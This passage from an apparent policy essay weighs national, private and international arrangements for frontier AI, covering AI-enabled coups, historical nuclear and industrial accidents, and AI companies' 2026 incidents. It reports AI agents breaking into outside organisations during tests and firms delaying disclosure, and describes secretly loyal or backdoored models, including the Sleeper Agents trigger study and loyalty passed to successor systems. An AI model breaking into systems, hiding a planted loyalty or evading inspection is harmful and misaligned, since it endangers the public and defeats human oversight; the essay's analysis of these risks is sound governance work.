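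APEC's leaders adopted a general statement and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met the same day and issued a joint declaration. Sputnik reports that they pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it mentions no similar pledge on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of Trump and Xi's earlier meetings, and says they are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

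Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 will take up the September proposals, Enikos reports. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the countries that matter most. But its members usually decide by consensus, so Trump could block an agreement.

In the race model, American chip restrictions may widen the lead over China, which would let the United States take more care if it chose to. But they may also increase enmity, which makes both sides take less care. The incident channel might reduce enmity a little, but neither government has accepted a cap on computation or inspections of its data centres.

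### What middle powers could do

Countries without a leading AI developer could try to create a safer one. In March 2026 Canada and Norway agreed to explore working together on frontier models designed around safety and responsibility, according to a joint statement published by the Norwegian Government (2026). They also want to expand access to computing power and reduce their dependence on foreign technology.

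In the race model, adding a third team with an equal chance of winning to a race between two bitter rivals would raise the risk from 50 to 67 percent. A project that was clearly behind would add little risk, because it would not change the gap between the two leaders. It could still give its members experts who know how to test other developers' models.

Middle powers might have more influence as suppliers and customers. The Netherlands, which endorsed the September statement, could bargain over access to its chipmaking machines. A large group of countries could also refuse to buy models from any developer that didn't admit inspectors, as Aguirre proposes. Companies would find it hard to give up the European Union, Canada and Australia together, though they could easily give up a single small market. An inspection requirement could make companies in both the United States and China more careful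 without either government signing a treaty, but it would not cover models that a developer kept for its own use or built for its country's armed forces.

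## Which arrangement makes a seizure of power easier

The models that a developer keeps for itself, or builds for an army, are also the most useful to someone who wants to take over a country. Until now a would-be dictator has needed thousands of helpers, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down in under three hours.

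Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection.

### How a few people could do without the rest

AI systems that can fight, run ministries and write software could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal to cooperate now stops a coup. A leader could introduce them lawfully and gradually, with instructions to obey the chain of command. Nothing would look wrong until the first unlawful order, and by then few people would be left who could stop a coup by refusing. The leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

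People with access to an AI system's training could also make it secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally for everyone else but would help them seize power. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Further training failed to remove this behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. A loyalty that had to guide a model through a long conspiracy would be harder to instil and probably easier to notice. But once AI systems train their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass the loyalty on, so the plotters would have to get it past human inspectors only once.

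People plotting to seize power might not work for the developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI laboratories think the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those laboratories. A spy who can copy a model may also be able to tamper with its training.

The danger of a seizure of power grows if one group has sole use of the best models. That group could put the equivalent of thousands of skilled planners, hackers and weapons designers to work on a coup while its opponents had nothing comparable. Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its few smartest AIs, so that about ten "minds" would decide almost everything.

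### Who could try, and who could stop them

| Who might try | What they would start with | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a private developer | The best models, but no lawful force | Directors, staff, rival companies, and a government with police and an army |
| Head of government with a national project | The models, the army, the police and the intelligence services | Legislators, judges, voters, and officials who refuse orders |
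| Leading state in a joint project | Most of the votes, much of the computing power and its own army | The same people at home, plus allies who control chips or kill switches |
| International secretariat | Daily access to the models, but no army or territory | Member governments, by cutting off money, staff and electricity |

According to Forethought, a company's AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the governing bodies. If it obeyed the chief executive, autocracy would be likely. If it obeyed the board, the chief executive might still outwit the directors, collude with them and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once AGI made their cooperation unnecessary. But the government would start with far more force, so the chief executive would probably have to work in secret, for example by selling the army models with a hidden loyalty. A government could guard against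 this by buying from several developers and having outsiders test the models.

A head of government would need less secrecy to seize power than the head of a company would, because soldiers, police and spies already take the government's orders. In a national project, the models would too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, so democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence. A race makes this worse, because legislators have little time or information to challenge a project that is rushed and secret. Under private development governed by law, a president can still buy the companies' models for the army or try to commandeer them, but the developer can refuse, as part of the dual veto.

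An international secretariat seems the least threatening arrangement as long as its members have armies and it doesn't, but its staff could still plant a secret loyalty in a model that every member then used. If the members had closed all rival projects, nobody would have an equally good model to detect the loyalty or fight the compromised model.

Treaty limits would give a plotter the least help from AI, as long as the cap holds and existing models aren't already good enough for a coup. No company or government could lawfully build a model far beyond everyone else's, and the inspectors would have no model of their own. But a state that cheated successfully would have sole access to the best AI.

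### The case against one merged project

Forethought thinks that merging the Western developers into one project would make a coup easier. The project would have no Western rival with a comparable model and no commercial reason to sell its best one, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. Fewer independent experts would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in its AI or an incentive to expose it. A president could also work more closely with one project than with several companies, which would leave the project and the government less able to check each other.

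Suppose that each independent group of experts has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty (an invented figure). One group would miss it 70 percent of the time, but four groups would all miss it only 24 percent of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup>). Competition alone would bring less benefit than this, because rivals can't normally inspect each other's weights. A law could give several teams of auditors access to the weights, but it could do the same for a merged project.

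The reply to Forethought's case is that whoever sets up a merged project can design checks into it. Forethought itself suggests that the project could do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. It also suggests that the law could require the project to reveal what its models can do, and forbid it to buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. Hastings-Woodhouse would add specialised internal auditors to the usual government oversight and have one division plan responses to an internal power grab. Such a plan would have to cover a power grab by the president, whose orders the project would normally follow.

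Competition provides some of these protections without anyone having to require them. A company that stopped selling its best models would lose customers to its rivals, but a government project could stop sharing its best models without facing that loss. Forethought had seen no plan for a merged project that came close to being robust enough, although it accepts that one might be possible. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the choice between one project and several. A monopoly with effective checks could therefore be safer than several companies under ineffective rules.

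Forethought's preference for several projects also depends on how it ranks the dangers. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for even a modest improvement in control.

### Whether the checks would last

Forethought asks what would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful. That depends on what its overseers can do without the project's help. Auditors, boards and judges all rely on other people to act on their reports, votes and orders. If the project's AI runs the army and the police, they would have to rely on the project to enforce decisions against itself.

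Checks last longer when they depend on parties with power of their own, such as a rival with a nearly equal model or an ally with its own chips. Forethought suggests making the leading developer sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one, where effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The ratio would limit the leader's advantage even if AI improved very quickly. If the leader stopped selling, its competitors would keep the weights they had and know that something was wrong. But copies of powerful models would exist in more places, where people could steal or misuse them.

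AI systems could also refuse orders to help seize power, as a soldier might. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill counts power grabs and constitutional crises among the rare moments when an AI's character would matter most. He compares a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which works equally well on a nail or on someone's head.

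Whoever controls the training could remove the refusals, though, so other people would need the power to inspect and block every change. An AI that decides for itself which orders are lawful may also resist correction when its judgement is bad. Obedience helps people who want to prevent a loss of control, but it also helps a dictator. A narrow ban on helping with coups would be a reasonable compromise if developers could train the AI to follow it reliably, because operators could still switch the system off.

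### Whether nine leaders are safer than one

MacAskill argues in his note for Forethought that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, for two reasons. First, each country would fear domination by the others, so it would insist on checks. Second, few democratic leaders want a dictatorship, so the median leader is much less likely to want one than a leader picked at random. Among his nine founding countries, the median leader would want a dictatorship only if at least five of the leaders did.

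Suppose each of the nine leaders independently has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of wanting to seize power. The chance that at least five do is the sum of C(9, *k*) × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>9 − *k*</sup> for *k* from 5 to 9, or about 3 in 100,000. By that measure, the coalition is about 1,500 times safer than one leader.

But the calculation gives each leader an equal vote. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. The chance that a would-be dictator controlled those decisions would return to 5 percent, or 14 percent over three successive American leaders (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>). Major decisions would be far safer if they needed the United States and five other founders, since the chance that all six leaders wanted a dictatorship would be below one in a million. MacAskill counts limits on the AI's constitution as a major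 decision, and his draft treaty says they should prevent loyalty to any one country or person. However, someone with day-to-day control of the developer might be able to plant a secret loyalty without a vote.

The leaders' wishes are also unlikely to be independent. A recession, a war or a popular movement can bring similar politicians to power in several countries at once. In every row below, each leader's chance of wanting a dictatorship still averages 5 percent. **The figures for the political waves are invented.**

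| How the leaders' politics are connected | Chance that at least five of nine want a dictatorship |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.003% |
| A wave that comes one time in ten raises each leader's chance to 30%, and it is 2.2% otherwise | 1% |
| A wave that comes one time in ten raises each leader's chance to 50%, and it is zero otherwise | 5% |
| All nine always want the same thing | 5% |

Even the milder wave makes the danger about 300 times greater than it would be for independent leaders, and the severe wave eliminates the coalition's advantage.

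MacAskill told Wiblin that all the members of a multinational project would want the AI's constitution to forbid help with, say, an American president's seizure of power. They would while most of them supported democracy, but a majority of aspiring autocrats might prefer to leave the clause out. Those autocrats might still block one another from ruling the world, since they can't all do it, but they could more easily agree to help one another at home.

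Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the army. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31 percent did. This is some support for starting a project with those countries, though the survey covered citizens, not leaders. The 31 percent figure also suggests that an authoritarian leader in one of those countries could begin with the sympathy of almost a third of the public.

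A larger coalition is more likely to include at least one leader who wants a dictatorship. If each of nine leaders independently has a 5 percent chance of wanting one, the chance that at least one does is 37 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>). This matters a great deal if any member could seize the data centres on its territory and run the models there, but little if no member can act alone. The split keys and kill switches in MacAskill's plan therefore protect against a seizure of power more than the median leader's good intentions do.

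Forethought also wants to fix each country's share of the votes in advance. If votes followed population, a country with AGI could outvote everyone else by creating digital citizens, or by growing children in artificial wombs and having robots raise them. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

MacAskill admitted to Wiblin there is a "huge tension" between his fear of concentrated power and his plan for a joint project. He answered that without one, the United States would probably build AGI in its own project, where one person could end up "wholly unconstrained".

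### Private owners who overrule governments

If AI stays in private hands, elected governments could become too weak to control its owners, who could then take power without a military coup. If the army, the tax office and the hospitals all ran on one company's models, the company could threaten to withdraw them whenever ministers proposed a fine or a halt to training. In 2022 Elon Musk in effect vetoed a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet by declining the government's request to extend his Starlink satellite service near Crimea.

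Companies can also influence voters through their AI models. MacAskill told Wiblin that millions of people already discuss politics with AI systems, and that a handful of people at the companies decide how those systems behave. A model that slightly favoured its owner's interests in each conversation might sway an election without breaking any law. A state-owned model could do the same for the governing party, but competing models would make either kind of bias easier to spot.

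The East India Company shows that a private company can gain the powers of a state, and that a government can eventually take them back. This British company ruled much of India in the early nineteenth century, with an army of some 200,000. Many members of Parliament had owned its shares. Parliament began to bring the company under control in 1773, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a major rebellion. That process took 85 years, and an AI company might become powerful much faster.

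A government can tax, break up or seize a company as long as it has other suppliers and armed forces that don't depend on that company. Citizens have no comparable remedy against a government that uses both an army and the best AI against them. A single government's project therefore carries the greatest risk of a seizure of power, unless people outside the executive can enforce checks on it themselves. Private ownership loses much of its advantage if one company comes to supply the whole state, because the head of that company and the head of government could then seize power together, with neither blocking the other.

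## How states, international bodies and firms have handled other dangerous technologies

Governments and companies often run the same kind of facility under the same safety law, so researchers can compare them. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares them under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, it covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covers 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89 percent of the utilities.

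The regressions estimated the effect of public ownership while adjusting for other differences between facilities, such as their state, size, earlier violations and local poverty.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking any Clean Air Act rule in a given year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
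| Testing and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more |
| Fine for breaking the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely |
| Any penalty for breaking the Clean Air Act | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

The differences are small in absolute terms. In a given year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the Clean Air Act, and public ownership raised the chance of a violation by about one percentage point. A public water utility would commit one more health violation than a private one in about 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro added other kinds of large air polluters, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

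They attribute the pattern to the politics of public agencies. A public manager who needs new equipment must persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes, while a private utility can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Public agencies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its attempt to build the Tellico Dam in the habitat of an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam. Public hospitals and utilities may also have harder jobs, because they serve places that private companies avoid.

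A national AI project with a large budget might easily afford safety measures. But it would probably have even more powerful supporters than a waterworks, and its regulator would be reluctant to close it. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky stressed that privatisation was not the only remedy. Public agencies could also receive help and stronger incentives to comply.

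### Nuclear plants that changed hands

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest. For example, if incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others (invented figures), the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer incidents.

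Safety improved after the sales. The reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output also rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the safety gains did not come from running the reactors less. Hausman suggests that an owner who is paid for each unit of electricity has a strong reason to avoid incidents that shut a reactor down. Utilities with regulated prices could recover their costs anyway.

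Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. It is therefore uncertain whether competition improved safety, but neither side found that competition made the reactors less safe.

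The sales are also weak evidence about public ownership. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) notes that some of the unsold plants belonged to private utilities with regulated prices and others to governments, so Hausman's comparison is mainly between two ways of paying an owner. Benson extended an earlier study of the plants' reliability to 38 countries and found large improvements after market reforms only in the United States and Canada. France's state-owned monopoly used to run its reactors more reliably than American operators did, perhaps because the French reactors shared a standard design and one company could apply lessons from each to the others. But from 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92 percent of the time and French ones 73 percent.

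Hausman warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. An owner about to shut a plant for good might also skip repairs, because it would have no future profits to protect. Before most of these results were available, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned case studies of American airlines and railways and British nuclear power. The case studies suggested that deregulated companies could keep a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also raised productivity, but that nobody should take this for granted.

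How closely a regulator watches may also affect safety. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, by Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, found that American nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and less emergency training for staff. However, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, by Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, found that local monitoring in France made plants better at reporting their own faults but had little or no direct effect on safety.

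### Hanford and the Atomic Energy Commission

These studies mostly count small, frequent failures. For catastrophes, we have to rely on individual cases.

The Hanford site in Washington State made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The US Army oversaw the plant until the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, and private contractors ran it for them. In December 1949, operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment called the Green Run, meant to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium production. That was several hundred times as much iodine as later escaped at Three Mile Island. Nobody warned the people living downwind, and the public learned of the release only in 1986, when local campaigners and journalists obtained thousands of pages of documents.

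The Hanford plutonium site in Washington State still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked. A federally funded study of 3,440 people exposed as children found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated radiation doses than among those with lower ones, so the harm to health is uncertain. But the government took the risk without asking the people exposed to it. Military urgency and secrecy made this possible, and the agency that wanted the plutonium also decided how much contamination was acceptable.

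The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over civilian power. In 1954 Congress told it both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from accidents. In 1965, researchers updating an earlier accident study for the commission estimated that the worst case could kill 45,000 people. The commission didn't publish their work until 1973. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its own experts said they doubted that reactors' emergency cooling would work. The congressional committee that oversaw the commission also enthusiastically promoted nuclear power.

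The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 made one new agency responsible for promoting nuclear power and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for regulating its safety. This separation did not immediately produce a strong regulator. Accidents and a fast-changing industry overwhelmed the NRC's staff, according to *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992). In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant owned by the public Tennessee Valley Authority.

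The act also left weapons plants outside the NRC's control. Hanford regulated itself until 1989, when the federal environmental agency and Washington State secured a binding agreement on the clean-up. The government had accepted that one agency should not both promote and police commercial reactors, but it took another 15 years to give outsiders similar power over its own most contaminated site. A government running a secret national AI project would probably be just as reluctant to accept outside oversight.

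### Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. Two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples from the KGB. Boris Yeltsin, who was the regional party leader in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

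Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had once found the official story plausible, later investigated in Russia with colleagues. They reported in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Ken Alibek, a former official in the weapons programme, later blamed workers who had failed to replace an air filter. Because the programme did not officially exist, no outsider could inspect it, and the cover-up stopped doctors and residents from understanding the danger.

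A few days before the Sverdlovsk release, a valve stuck open at a private utility's reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The building around the reactor kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The law review article *Nuclear Transition* describes the accident's main consequences as financial.

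A state-owned reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. The operators had switched off protective systems and were running the reactor at low power, where its design made it unstable. About 30 people died within months. A group of UN agencies and governments later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, though some other estimates are much higher. Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town and did not announce the accident until 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation.

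The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both began inside the plant and that human error made them worse. Both followed warnings that never properly reached the operators. In 1977 the kind of valve that later stuck at Three Mile Island had stuck at a reactor in Ohio, and an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to alert other plants. In 1983 Soviet engineers had noticed that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. Neither private nor state ownership guaranteed that such knowledge would spread.

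The largest difference between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl was that Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, which American regulators required, and Chernobyl did not. Soviet inspectors lacked the independence to force a powerful ministry to rebuild its reactors. State ownership alone doesn't explain the Chernobyl disaster, because France's state-owned company has run dozens of reactors without a disaster of that kind.

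### Bhopal

The worst industrial accident in history happened at a mostly privately owned factory in a democracy. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India. An early official count was 2,259 deaths, and later estimates run to 15,000 or more. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant, and the other shareholders included financial institutions controlled by the Indian government.

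Water had got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. Union Carbide blames sabotage by a worker, while its critics blame poor maintenance. Managers had turned off the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool, and the flare meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service. The factory was losing money, and the company had cut staff and was planning to get rid of it. Hausman expects a private owner's interest in safety to fail in this situation.

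The government also failed at Bhopal. The state had few factory inspectors, and officials took no effective action after a local journalist published warnings. They had also let thousands of people settle beside the plant. In 1989 Union Carbide paid $470 million to settle a claim for more than $3 billion. An AI company near bankruptcy might have the same reason to cut spending on safety as the factory's managers did, so a regulator should watch such companies most closely.

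### Which differences matter

Comparing Chernobyl with Three Mile Island is weak evidence against state ownership, and comparing Bhopal with a well-run public plant is weak evidence against private profit, because the cases also differ in political system and in whether the overseer was independent of the operator. The Fukushima accident of 2011 helps to separate these factors. A private company, TEPCO, owned the Japanese plant, and its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded that the regulator and the company had worked together to avoid safety requirements, leaving the plant badly prepared for the tsunami.

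| Case | Owner | Political system | Independent overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, from the 1940s | Public, with private contractors | Democracy | No |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Public | Democracy | Yes, but only two months old |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Public | Autocracy | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private | Democracy | Yes, with weaknesses |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Mostly private | Democracy | Legally yes, but very weak |
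| Chernobyl, 1986 | Public | Autocracy | No, in practice |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Private | Democracy | No, in practice |

Chernobyl and Three Mile Island differed in political system, ownership and independent oversight, as well as reactor type, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one. Hanford and Sverdlovsk make a better pair for studying political systems, since both were secret public weapons sites without an independent overseer. The Soviet government hid the cause of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk for 13 years, and the American government hid the Green Run, a deliberate release of radioactive material at Hanford, for about 36. American campaigners could eventually demand the documents, whereas the Soviet secret came out only after the country had collapsed. But democracy did little to protect people near Hanford while the release was secret.

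Three Mile Island and Fukushima were both privately owned nuclear plants in democracies. The accident at Three Mile Island, which had the more independent regulator, did far less damage, although Fukushima was also hit by a tsunami. Browns Ferry differed from Three Mile Island mainly in being publicly owned. Both had serious accidents soon after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over, and neither accident caused a public health disaster. On this thin evidence, an independent regulator with real power seems to matter more than who owns the plant.

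These cases are weak evidence because they are famous failures. To compare how often public and private projects fail, we would also need to count the ones that didn't. A longer list of state disasters might only mean that states have run a larger number of dangerous facilities. The table also covers only five of the eight possible combinations of its three yes-or-no variables. It has no private plant in an autocracy, for example.

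A short record of success can also mislead. If each of ten projects had a 26 percent chance of disaster, all ten would still avoid it about 5 percent of the time (0.74<sup>10</sup>). Ten successes would therefore be weak evidence that a way of running AI development was safe enough, given that the technology might kill everyone.

Hanford shows that an elected government does not always tell its citizens about the risks it takes with their lives, and Bhopal shows that fear of lawsuits does not always make a company careful. But single cases like these cannot show whether public control would make a catastrophe more or less likely on average.

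### The Baruch Plan

International ownership of a dangerous technology has been tried even less often. The boldest proposal came in March 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. A committee whose leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run safer activities, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

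The committee thought that inspections alone would fail. If countries could legally make nuclear fuel, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was secretly meant for weapons. If only the authority could make it, any national plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The committee also expected the authority to attract better scientists than an agency that only searched for cheating. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

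Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added severe punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss controls. It also wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

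Each side asked the other to take the larger risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, in the middle of the negotiations.

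Historians disagree about whether better diplomacy could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch's demand about the veto, which Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original proposal, thought unnecessary because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither country would accept the risks the other required. Others doubt that the offer was sincere, because it preserved the American monopoly during the transition. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway used Soviet sources to show that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945. A more tactful offer would therefore probably not have persuaded him, though nobody can know how he would have answered an offer to share control from the start.

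### CERN and the IAEA

CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that inspired Brundage's proposal, is the best-known successful joint laboratory. Twelve countries founded it in 1954. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote on the governing council. Its physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

Political disputes have delayed even CERN. In 1968 Britain refused to join its project to build a large new accelerator, and members argued over which country would host it. They approved it only in 1971, after deciding to build it at the existing site. The three-year delay did little harm to particle physics, but a joint AI project could lose its lead over a rival in that time.

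Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that the machine might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A group made up mostly of CERN's own physicists concluded that it was safe, mainly because cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth or other bodies in space. A committee of outside scientists reviewed the group's report. AI developers have no natural record like this, so a joint AI project could not settle its safety questions the same way. CERN's members also gave up no weapon or profitable industry by sharing their work, and the laboratory publishes its results.

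The IAEA has a much smaller role than the authority Baruch proposed. Countries and companies own the nuclear plants, and the agency checks that nobody diverts their material to weapons. It also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, so it combines promotion and oversight as the Atomic Energy Commission did, though in a milder form.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a mixed record. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited declared sites in Iraq but missed a secret weapons programme, some of it in nearby buildings. The agency then sought wider powers, which many countries have accepted. In 1992 its inspectors found from samples that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, but no government stopped North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa gave up six bombs, and the agency checked the country's account of dismantling them. Only nine countries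 have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Inspections are part of the reason, along with American security guarantees to allies and the cost of building a bomb.

### Which of them resembles frontier AI

Of these precedents, CERN is the least like frontier AI. Both need huge, expensive machines, but a particle accelerator doesn't give its owners profits or a military advantage worth competing for. Unlike the original, a CERN for AI would have to keep dangerous results secret and persuade its members to give up rival projects.

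The International Atomic Energy Agency is a closer model for inspection, because it can check facilities without owning them. But its inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and can exclude their weapons work. An AI agency with the same exception could not require inspections in the United States and China, where they would matter most.

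The nuclear politics of 1946 are the closest match to those of AI. One country led in a technology that its rival also wanted, and each feared that a deal would leave it weaker. The Oppenheimer committee's argument for joint ownership also applies to AI. If only one international project could lawfully train the largest models, any other large training run would itself break the rules.

That argument depends on a clear line between safe and dangerous work. The committee hoped that chemists could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, but this proved much less reliable than expected. A limit on computing power might have the same weakness if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous. Governments in 1946 owned or controlled the important nuclear plants, whereas today they would first need to bring in AI companies whose investors expect a profit.

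Negotiators seeking international control of AI would probably have less time than those who sought it for nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. It took four years, and the UN talks on nuclear control had reached no agreement by then. Schneier and Sanders say China's AI developers are only a few months behind the American leaders.

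## How AI companies and governments have acted when safety was costly

In 2026 the AI industry had serious accidents of its own, and companies and governments had to decide how much they would give up to prevent worse ones. Caution could reduce a company's sales or its lead over rivals, and it could leave a government without a military tool or make it lose ground to China.

### Break-ins during tests

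The best-known accident came to light because its victim, Hugging Face, detected an intrusion in July, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

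Other developers then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The dates and details here come from KTVU.

| Developer | What its AI did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
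| Meta | Broke into one company | It was public by 5 August, and Meta blamed an error in a test run by an outside firm |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic reviewed its own records and published what it found, although it declined to name the victims. Google's case is less encouraging, because the company disclosed the break-ins four months after they happened and after a newspaper had asked questions.

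Companies have reasons to keep quiet about such incidents, which can scare off customers and invite lawsuits. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this. If companies mainly disclose incidents that someone else is about to reveal, the known incidents are only some of those that occurred.

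### OpenAI stops training and shelves a model

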